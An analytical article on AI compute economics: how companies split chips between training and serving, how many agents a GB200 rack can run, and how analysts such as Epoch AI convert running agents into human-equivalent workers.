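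Growth could also account for much of the lean towards training. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic's close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At fourfold growth, spending doubles in six months. If c is 1 and Anthropic trains models about six months before customers use them, it should now spend twice as much on training models as on running them, which would put training at 67 percent of the total. Anthropic's R&D share is about that, although the six-month gap is an assumption and R&D includes experiments.

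### Customers now or a better model later

The theory minimises the compute needed to reach a given performance, but companies also care about income. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most $2.4 billion of compute to serve customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or almost $7 for each dollar of that compute. According to its prospectus, customers wanted more than it could supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the same shortage across the industry in April. Anthropic could presumably have earned more that year by moving chips from research to serving customers, even if those it turned away would have paid less than average.

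It kept about two thirds of its compute for other purposes anyway. Patel thinks the leading companies expect to earn far more from general AI than they could by serving customers today, and he expects them to shift further towards training. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research. A company that believes this will treat research as necessary even to keep its present income.

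Competition also shortens the time a model has to earn back its cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total revenue was about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship model. Inference compute cost about $4 billion over the same period, assuming that inference spending tracked revenue through the year. The remaining $2 billion had to cover other operating costs before it could go towards development, and OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for the full year was about $9 billion.

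Competitive pressure can make final training runs smaller even while total R&D compute grows. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because competitors were so close that it didn't have time for a larger run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI expected the company's next flagship model to use more training compute again.

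Investors' money lets AI companies spend this much on research before customers pay for it. According to Zitron, OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and $34 billion in costs, including $19.2 billion for all R&D. Anthropic's compute cost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. Some of the money comes from the companies that supply the chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic while also selling it compute, reselling Claude and competing with it.

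Long contracts now limit how quickly a company can change its plans. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic can leave most of the large contracts that Tom's Hardware lists only in special circumstances, such as a supplier's failure to deliver, but its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the spending. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still have the chips and may use more of them for research simply because it has already paid for them. When demand is unexpectedly high, the company has to buy extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher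 price.

A company can make a similar adjustment every day. It needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so some would sit idle at night if they were used only for serving. If serving takes 60 percent of the chips at the peak but 40 percent on average, the difference frees an average of a fifth of the chips for research at little extra cost. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning suits these gaps because it can stop and start without delaying customers. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but doesn't disclose how it allocates that compute or how much of its research runs on spare serving capacity.

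However, some chips are better suited to one use than the other. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre contains several generations of chips, which makes large training runs inefficient because every chip must finish each step at about the same time. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to keep in step. xAI has rented the site to Anthropic, which uses it for inference, according to Tom's Hardware.

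### The leading companies' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, out of 12 to 16 million worldwide. The AI divisions of Google and Meta may have used another 15 percent, which would put the combined share of all five below half.

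The range of 20 to 30 percent comes mainly from not knowing how many of the chips sold were already working. The company figures are also uncertain. Anthropic's is based on a memo in which its rival OpenAI put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported compute spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI checked its OpenAI estimate and got 1.74 million from electrical power and 1.64 million from spending.

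Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Google's cloud customers and the recommendation systems at Google and Meta account for some of it. Epoch AI thinks smaller language-model companies, people running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics probably account for some too. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may account for up to 5 percent.

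The leading companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI's simple projection is that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Their growth would have to slow sooner if Google, Meta and xAI grew as fast.

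After that, AI companies' compute can grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. For it to keep quadrupling each year, investment in chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. That investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such increases would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the economy. If investment stayed constant, progress could still continue, because companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

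Slower growth should also lower the share of compute that the companies spend on training, because demand for the next model would no longer exceed demand for the current one by as much. If c is 1 and training takes place six months before use, the best share for training is 67 percent when compute quadruples each year, 59 percent when it doubles, and 50 percent when it stops growing.

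## How many agents a chip can run

A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips can run an estimated 800 to 13,000 agents using Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depending on how much text each agent has to keep in context. The rule of 2N FLOP per token gives a much higher number. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The rack can do up to 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on numbers rounded to 4 bits, which would be enough for 11 million tokens a second, or 320,000 agents writing 35 tokens a second each. Most of the gap comes from memory, because chips that serve agents spend more time fetching numbers than calculating with them.

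### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving a request starts with *prefill*, in which the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chips can use each parameter they fetch from memory on thousands of tokens, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. For each token, the model also stores numbers, called keys and values, that later tokens will need for attention. This KV cache saves the model from reading the whole text again every time it adds a token.

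The model then writes its answer one token at a time in the *decode* stage. For every token, the chips fetch the parameters again, along with the whole KV cache. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters in total, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack's memory can deliver at most 576 terabytes a second, so fetching all the parameters takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a thousandth of that time.

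Operators therefore serve many users in a batch. The chips fetch the parameters once per round and use them to write one token for every user. (Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, so a handful of users would need only some of its parameters, but a hundred or more need nearly all of them.) But each user's KV cache is different, so the chips have to fetch every cache separately. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, after compression. Compressing the cache roughly triples or quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decoding. Designers accept this because the chips have plenty of spare capacity for arithmetic at that stage.

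### Batch size and context length

Real racks fall short of their specifications. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI compared its model of serving with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The best fit had chips reaching 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With those values, the time a GB200 rack takes to write one token for each of B agents is

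time = 5 ms + (500 GB + B × cache size) / 173 TB per second

The table applies this to agents with 8,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. It assumes that the rack has already processed the context and only has to generate output.

| Agents per rack | Tokens per second each, 8,000-token context | Rack total | Tokens per second each, 128,000-token context | Rack total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 | 95 | 9,500 |
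| 800 | 109 | 87,000 | 35 | 28,000 |
| 2,800 | 80 | 225,000 | 12 | 35,000 |
| 12,800 | 35 | 447,000 | does not fit in memory | – |

With short contexts, going from 100 agents to 800 slows each agent by only an eighth, because most of the time is spent fetching the parameters, which all the agents share. With long contexts, 800 caches take up 3.6 terabytes, seven times the size of the model, so adding more agents to the batch brings little further saving. Going from 800 to 2,800 agents cuts each one's speed by almost two thirds and raises their combined speed by only a quarter. A few more agents than that would fill the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory.

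At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI thinks is about the slowest speed users find acceptable, the rack can run 12,800 agents with the short context (about 180 per chip) or 800 with the long one (about 11 per chip).

The number of active parameters has surprisingly little effect on how many copies of a model a rack can run. Suppose the example model with 100 billion active parameters uses all its parameters for every token, and its cache takes as much memory per token as Kimi's. It needs three times as many FLOP per token as Kimi outside attention, but its parameters take up only 50 gigabytes. A rack could run about 900 copies of it at the same speed and with 128,000 tokens of context, slightly more than the 800 for Kimi. It could run far fewer copies of a model with a less compact cache.

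Reading new text takes a lot of arithmetic, so arithmetic can replace memory as the limit. Operators can do some of this reading while decoding leaves the arithmetic units idle, a technique called chunked prefill. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack if every request has a new 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, and at about 130 users if the new prompts are 25,000 tokens. Beyond that point, more users only slow each other down. *Speculative decoding* helps when memory is the limit. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, which can triple the speed of decoding. Epoch AI puts the gain at 1.6 to 2 times once prefill is included.

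Software and the connections between chips also make a large difference. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites measurements in which NVIDIA's B200 chip, running the same model, generated 941 tokens a second in a server with eight chips and 4,130 in a rack with 72. One likely reason is that a larger group of chips can share a single copy of the parameters, so each chip has less to fetch and more room for caches. In another case, an AMD chip went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second in three months after three changes to open-source software. Software changes can therefore make an estimate of agents per chip out of date even when the hardware stays the same.

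### Measuring concurrent agents

In November 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard tests of AI hardware, published measurements of the same trade-off on a 72-chip system from NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin generation. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system served either five requests at once at 161 tokens a second each, or 1,536 requests at 32 tokens a second each. Total output was 61 times as high in the second case, but each user got a fifth of the speed. Ninety percent of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds in the first case and within 9.2 seconds in the second.

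Agents are harder to test than single requests because they alternate between writing and using tools, and their context grows as they work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software. A session can last up to 200 turns, and its context can grow to more than 100,000 tokens. The benchmark also reproduces the pauses while tools run, which have a median of about one second and a maximum of five seconds.

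For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the benchmark started with three levels of service:

| Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Longest wait for the first token, for 95% of requests |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the largest number it can sustain. Artificial Analysis divides that number by the power the chips use to get agents per megawatt. In the first results, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB200, supported far more agents than the older Hopper generation, in total and per megawatt. Full racks also did better than single servers.

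The comparison somewhat favours the newest NVIDIA chips because NVIDIA tuned the software settings for its own B300 and GB300 systems. Artificial Analysis set up the older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself and warns that both may have more room to improve. The power figures cover only the chips and their memory, so a whole data centre, with its cooling and network, would support fewer agents per megawatt. The pauses are also short, whereas an agent that waits ten minutes for a long test to finish writes nothing but still needs its cache kept somewhere. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can force operators to move caches from the chips' own memory to slower memory or drives.

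Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now uses total throughput at each speed as the main result, instead of a maximum number of agents. This shows the whole trade-off between throughput and speed, but the total includes every input token, even those read from cache.

### Why token counts overstate work

Agents send the same text to the model repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to its context. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000, for a total of 5.05 million. Only 100,000 of those tokens are new. The other 98 percent come from the cache, so the total is about 50 times the number of tokens the model had to process.

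The recorded sessions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* follow a similar pattern, with requests averaging about 27,000 input tokens and a median output of about 150. A company could report a large rise in tokens because its agents hold longer conversations, even if they finish no more tasks.

Cached tokens skip prefill, so the 2N rule shouldn't count them again, but they still take up memory, and the chips must read them for every token the agent writes. The number of new tokens is a better guide to how much arithmetic an agent needs, and the size of its context to how much of the chip it occupies, but neither measures whether the agent did anything useful.

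### The Inference Performance Index

Chip sales are usually added up in H100-equivalents, which compare only arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

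On this measure one GB300, an improved version of the GB200, is worth eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Memory capacity can explain part of this. If the model were Kimi K2.6, each cache would take 9.2 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and the model's parameters would fill almost half of it, leaving room for about nine agents per chip. In a GB300 rack the parameters would fill only 2 percent of the memory, leaving room for about 31 agents per chip. On memory capacity alone, then, a GB300 would be worth three or four H200s. Faster memory, faster links and better support for 4-bit arithmetic would have to account for the rest of its advantage.

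The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against the newer Kimi K3, the measured throughput of a GB300 was about half of what the index predicted. The shortfall may be smaller for the H200, because its software has had longer to mature. If so, the GB300's real advantage over the H200 is less than eightfold.

The size of that advantage affects estimates of how fast the world's capacity is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales up to the second quarter of 2026 and estimated that the capacity to run agents on all chips sold to date had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The ixbt.com article gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies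 sold, so the true uncertainty is wider if the index is inaccurate.

Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips, which made up half of the world's peak computing capacity in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its capacity to run agents. Google's TPUv7 accounted for another 14 percent.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually favourable. On the index, a Vera Rubin chip scores only about 2.2 times as high as a GB300, while a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200. Sales volumes alone are unlikely to make up the difference, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

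### Supply and demand for tokens

Before it had the index, Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It imagined every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips, running Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second or more per user. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The answer depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

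| New prompt tokens | Tokens written per request | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year, in line with computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, but in the long run the slower of the two limits capacity. The later figure of 4.6 is for a different kind of work. The index assumes that nearly all of an agent's context is already in the cache, so better memory and larger racks raise it more.

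Demand is much harder to estimate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. If its models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 130 million a second, which the chips in the table could easily supply. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all companies at about 5 billion a second, which probably also includes a lot of input. Both counts had grown about tenfold in a year.

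Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if all programmers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at the companies that use it most. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million written tokens per employee per day if the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote. Some of Apple's engineers could reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million programmers worldwide use AI daily, so at these rates they would use between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second in total.

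If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. If the two estimates are taken to be for the same date, demand would exceed supply after between five months and three years with 25,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, demand would exceed supply after ten months on the low estimate and would already be eight times supply on the high one. Even if supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the ratio would rise 2.2-fold a year.

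The high estimate is probably too high for 2026, since Apple's $300 is a limit on engineers' use and most people don't reach their limits. The low estimate depends on the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. If Meta's employees used mostly coding agents and the ratio was 100 to 1, the models wrote only about 230,000 tokens a day per employee, and the estimate falls to about 40 million a second. Tenfold growth in token counts may come partly from agents rereading longer contexts, or from people switching to small models that take far less compute per token.

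The supply estimate has problems too, some of which make it too low and others too high. Epoch AI treats every prompt as new. If the 128,000 tokens were already cached, the formula used above for one rack would give about 1.3 billion tokens a second for the same chips instead of 500 million. The estimate also leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's computing power. On the other hand, it assumes every Blackwell chip is serving users, while the leading AI companies were using less than half of their compute for that. Kimi K2.6 is also probably a good deal smaller than the best closed models, which would need more chips to produce the same number of tokens.

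Epoch AI acknowledges most of these weaknesses and calls its estimates highly uncertain. Its conclusion that capacity for long-context work will run short first is more reliable than any date it gives, because each long-context agent uses so much memory. By May 2026, Anthropic had already cut usage limits at busy hours and was encouraging customers to work at quieter times.

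## Converting running agents into human-equivalent workers

The chips on which OpenAI ran its models in autumn 2025 were equivalent to about 100,000 human workers by one method and 80 million by another. The methods differ in how much running AI they count as one human-equivalent worker, meaning the amount that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. Analysts set that amount in four main ways.

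### Four conversion methods

| Method | Calculation | Main assumption | Workers equal to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain compute | Compute in use ÷ compute of a human brain | AI needs as much compute as a brain to do the same work | 0.02 |
| Speed of thought | Tokens produced ÷ tokens of human thought | A model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought | 13 |
| Tokens per task | Tokens produced ÷ tokens a model uses on a day's worth of human tasks | Other work resembles the tested tasks | 0.4 to 4 |
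| Working hours | Agent-hours ÷ human working hours | An agent does as much in an hour as a person | 3 |

The last column applies each method to one copy of the example model with 100 billion active parameters. The copy generates 35 tokens a second around the clock, or 3 million a day, and is compared with people who work eight hours a day.

By the 2N rule, the copy uses 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. The copy uses 0.7 percent of that but runs three times as long as a working day, so it counts as 2 percent of a worker.

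A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so the copy equals 13 people when measured by speed of thought. The range for tokens per task comes from tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such tasks takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

The brain method gives so few workers because today's models use little compute for each token. With 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the example model could write 5,000 tokens a second, while a person thinks at about eight tokens a second. The method might be about right for a future system that could do everything a person does and needed as much compute as a brain. It fits current models badly because they do some tasks with far less compute than a brain and can't do others at all.

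At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. Counting each hour it runs as an hour of human work implicitly assumes that the model needs 126,000 tokens to do that work, which is near the favourable end of the range for GPT-5.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla applied three of these methods to OpenAI. They first estimated how many tokens the company's models produced each day, using two approaches.

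Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It assumed that the chips, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It also guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP.

The other estimate started with usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed they averaged 4,000 tokens each. Epoch added 25% for customers who connect their own software to the models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

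This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A message of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which is long for a chat reply, although reasoning that users don't see may account for some of it. If the true mean were 1,000 tokens, the usage estimate would fall to 5 trillion tokens a day. The chip estimate also has a tenfold range.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a working day gives about 80 million workers. AI 2027 puts human thinking speed at about 10 words a second instead of 6.3, which would reduce the result to 50 million. The result also depends heavily on which human activity one counts. Counting only what people type, at perhaps 50 words a minute, would raise it to nearly 600 million. Epoch AI chose thought because people think far more than they speak or write, but nobody has shown that a token of thought and a token from GPT-5 accomplish the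 same amount of work.

The task-based method avoids that comparison by using tests from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and checks whether AI systems can complete the same ones. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which is 3 to 33 times what the person would think in that time. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

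This is the best grounded of the three methods, since it counts the tokens a model used on measured pieces of work. But software tasks with a clear goal may not resemble other work, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the human rate of thought would suggest. Failed attempts also use tokens. If a model completes only half of the tasks it attempts, each finished task takes twice as many tokens, which halves the number of workers.

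Prices offer a rough check on the token counts. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour-long task costs $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the hour. The model therefore costs 1 to 20 percent as much as the engineer. Redwood Research's figure of about 3 percent for later models is within that range.

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale, so the 80 million figure seems to mainly affect the upper end of the interval. The interval extends beyond 80 million because the token count is also uncertain. At 100 trillion tokens a day, for instance, the estimate based on the speed of thought would be about 420 million workers.

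The estimate covers only tasks that OpenAI's models could already do. Almost every job includes other tasks, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

### The gap between brains and tokens

Epoch AI described the brain-based estimate as about 500 times smaller than its median of seven million, but its own figures give a much smaller gap. A supply of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. The median is 60 times that number, or 70 times the rounded figure of 100,000 that Epoch AI used.

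A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million workers. The article's subtitle refers to "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the ratio and the subtitle may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

The comparison also mixes different working hours, because the 116,000 brains work around the clock while the 7 million people work eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour days, the chips equal about 350,000 brains, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20. That is well within the uncertainty about how much compute matches a brain. If 10¹⁴ FLOP per second were enough, the method would give 3.5 million workers, which is inside the task-based range.

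Epoch AI's calculation also leaves out weekends. It compares a day of computing with a working day, as if people worked seven days a week. If people work five days a week and chips run all seven, the estimate should be multiplied by 7/5, which would raise the median from 7 million to about 10 million people.

### Cached tokens

The token methods give sensible results only for tokens that a model newly produces, but published totals may include cached text that agents reread. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there and people used 1.4 trillion. But more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which leaves at most 1.1 trillion new ones.

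Dividing the agents' full total by 240,000 would therefore give nearly seven times as many workers as the new tokens justify. The error can be larger for a single user. A call-centre consultancy found that 96 percent of the input to its coding agents was old conversation. Epoch AI avoided this problem for OpenAI by estimating the tokens that models generate. But it compared that estimate with Google's figure of 980 trillion tokens handled a month in July 2025, which may not measure the same thing.

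### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI counted agents instead of tokens, and for the whole industry instead of one company. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They summarise a longer report by Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*

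The calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 the industry could produce. Multiplying that total by the number of agents each chip can run gives 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

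Li and Bye convert agents into full-time jobs by comparing hours. An agent that never stops runs for 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent works as many hours as 168/40 = 4.2 employees. Together, the agents work the hours of 139 to 718 million full-time jobs. For comparison, they put the number of knowledge workers in the United States at about 100 million.

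The choice of model changes the result more than anything else. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 1.9 billion for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Measured by hours worked, 1.9 billion agents equal 8 billion full-time employees, roughly the world's population. But the method counts every hour equally, even though an hour of a cheaper model's work may produce much less than an hour of Fable 5's.

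A hardware test allows a rough check on the number of chips behind these figures. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 in the first results from AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used a similar number, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of these chips would then run only one to five agents on a leading model.

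Those 57.5 agents have contexts averaging only about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA, so fewer would fit if they spent days on one project.

Counting chips by their memory also assumes that other chips support as many agents per gigabyte as the GB300. In the same test, the older H200, with about half the memory, supported only 1.4 agents. Few of the chips shipped through 2027 will be that old. The GB300 and the similar B300 already supplied about 47 percent of the world's capacity to run agents in mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. But Google's and AMD's chips, which also need memory, may support a different number of agents per gigabyte than NVIDIA's.

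The figures for closed models are probably less certain than the one for DeepSeek. Their developers don't publish how many sessions fit on a chip, and Epoch AI lists the cost of an hour of agent time among its inputs. If Epoch AI inferred the hardware from prices that include profit, each agent needs fewer chips than it assumed, and the true number of agents is higher.

### Leaving chips for training

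Li and Bye multiply the whole supply of chips by the number of agents per chip, so their headline count leaves no chips for training models or running experiments. When they estimate how much revenue the agents might bring in, however, they assume that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers.

The table applies that share to the number of agents, along with an even split between training and running models:

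| Share of chips running agents | Agents on leading models | Full-time jobs, by hours | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full-time jobs, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33–171 million | 139–718 million | 1.9 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 50% | 17–86 million | 69–359 million | 950 million | 4.0 billion |
| 20% | 7–34 million | 28–144 million | 380 million | 1.6 billion |

Li and Bye conclude that agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. This is true across their whole range if every chip runs agents on leading models. If half the chips do, it fails at the low end, and if 20 percent do, it is true only near the top. The agents that a company uses for its own research would be in addition to the 20 percent, so the last row is a minimum for all agents rather than a forecast.

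The count also assumes that every chip is installed and busy. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware, and agents may have no work for part of the night. If the average agent is busy half the time, it works as many hours as 2.1 employees instead of 4.2.

No single company will control all of these chips. In late 2025, OpenAI had roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute and used about 44 percent of that to run models. A company with the same shares at the end of 2027 could run 1.8 to 9.4 million agents on leading models, which would work as many hours as 8 to 39 million full-time employees.

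The lower figure is barely above the 7 million workers estimated for OpenAI in 2025, when it had far fewer chips. The workforce would have grown since then, but the two estimates use different methods, and counting hours doesn't account for agents working faster than people. The leading models of 2026 may also need more hardware per session than GPT-5 did.

### The speed of different kinds of work

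An agent can write a report in minutes but may take longer than a person to fill in a form on a website. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees. It puts each one's output of code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's, which makes them equivalent to 68 million to 680 million people.

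Li measured 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity. At that rate, capacity would grow from 6.8 million in March 2026 to about 100 million by the end of 2027, which is within Epoch AI's range for leading models. The match may be partly luck, since growth will probably slow and a digital employee isn't necessarily the same as one running session.

For work in ordinary desktop software, the blog treats agents as no faster than people. On OSWorld, a test of such work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7 percent of the tasks and people 72.4 percent. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and later steps took longer than earlier ones.

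Most jobs combine both kinds of work, and the slower kind limits how much an agent can speed up the whole job. Suppose a person spends half the day writing and half clicking through software. An agent that writes ten times as fast but clicks at the same speed finishes in 55 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.5), so it does the work of 1.8 people. If it writes a hundred times as fast, it still does the work of only about 2 people. The multipliers of 10 to 100 therefore apply only to jobs that consist almost entirely of writing, and the average for office work could be much lower.

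### Running a model on the chips that trained it

A popular shortcut is to calculate how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it. The developer must already have those chips, so there is no need to estimate anyone's stock. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second each. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei gave a better-known estimate of "millions" of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on a cluster of the size expected for 2027.

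Such numbers follow from the rule that the compute used to train a model could instead run it on 3D tokens. If the cluster runs models as efficiently as it trains them, it can process those tokens in the time that training took. The number of copies is then

copies = 3D / (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The formula doesn't include model size, but more training data raises the number of copies. Davidson assumed that each generation of GPT would have ten times as much data as the last, so his projection rose from 300,000 copies to 3 million and then 30 million.

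Suppose the example model took 90 days to train on its 20 trillion tokens. Its cluster, about 3,900 H100s at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, could then process 60 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 0.67 trillion a day. At 35 tokens a second, this is enough for 220,000 copies. The four methods turn it into very different numbers of workers:

| Method | Workers equal to the training cluster |
|---|---|
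| Brain compute, eight-hour days | 4,600 |
| Tokens per task | 83,000 to 830,000 |
| Working hours, 40-hour week | 930,000 |
| Speed of thought | 2.8 million |

Equal efficiency is a doubtful assumption. The cluster would produce between 0.17 trillion and 1 trillion tokens a day if it ran models at 5 to 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed, the range Epoch AI gives. That widens the range for the two token methods from 83,000–2.8 million human-equivalent workers to 21,000–4.2 million.

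Memory can reduce the count further, because longer contexts take up more of it. About 21 racks of newer GB200 chips could train the model in 90 days. By the formula for agents per rack, the same racks could run about 310,000 copies with 8,000 tokens of context each, but only 19,000 with 128,000 tokens each.

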